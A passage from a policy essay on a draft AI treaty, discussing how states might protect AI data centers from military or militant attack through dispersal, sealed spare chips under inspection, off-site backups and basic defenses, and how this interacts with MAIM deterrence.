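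A no-attack clause between two states would not bind a third. Iran could have attacked data centers in the Gulf in 2026 without breaking any promise between the United States and China. The parties could invite other states to sign a separate pledge, as treaties creating nuclear-weapon-free zones invite nuclear powers to do. They could also promise to help any member whose declared sites were attacked. Neither step would do much to restrain a state already at war with the site's owner.

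Armed groups would ignore a clause against attacking data centers, but the clause could still require governments not to arm them, shelter them or give them the list of sites. Proving that a government had broken this rule would be difficult, as India and Pakistan's long arguments about militants show.

### Limiting the damage

Physical protection works against all of these attackers, whether they found the site on a treaty list or on a company's website. Vogt and Kollars (2026), in *Data Center Warfare*, expect the new AI megacampuses to become high-value strategic targets. The American Security Project treats keeping computing available during an attack as a national security priority. Mazarr's measures include dispersing and concealing equipment, hardening sites, actively defending them and building in redundancy. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing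 Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient instead of trying to win a race or restrict progress.

Dispersal also reduces the share of capacity that a country must keep spare. A country with five equal data centers that wants to survive the loss of any two can use only 60% of its total capacity in normal times. With ten sites it can use 80%, and with 20 sites 90%. But more sites also mean more visits by inspectors, and the draft treaty prohibits parties from spreading their chips over so many places that monitoring becomes infeasible. The parties could settle on a number of sites that inspectors can manage, which for a large country might well be 20 rather than five.

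Spare chips create another conflict. A country that stored 10,000 of them to replace losses would recover much faster from an attack, but a Verifier would worry that the country might install them secretly. The parties could seal the spares, count them toward any limit and let inspectors check the seals. The store should be well away from the data centers it would resupply, and its address would be one of the more sensitive entries on the list.

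Copies of data are easier to protect. Some of Amazon's customers lost data permanently in 2026 because all their copies were at sites that Iran had damaged. A state that doubts that its own territory is safe can keep copies abroad. Estonia backs up important government records in Luxembourg, under an agreement that gives the site protections similar to an embassy's. Each extra copy of a frontier model also gives thieves another chance to steal it, so a developer might keep one well-guarded backup rather than several.

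Supporters of MAIM would object that this protection makes a race harder to stop. The objection is fair for deep bunkers and secret sites, but weaker for basic measures such as guards, defenses against small drones, spare electrical equipment and off-site backups. These would help a great deal against a militant group or a minor power but much less against a determined attack by China or the United States, so a state could adopt them without giving up much of the mutual vulnerability that MAIM depends on.
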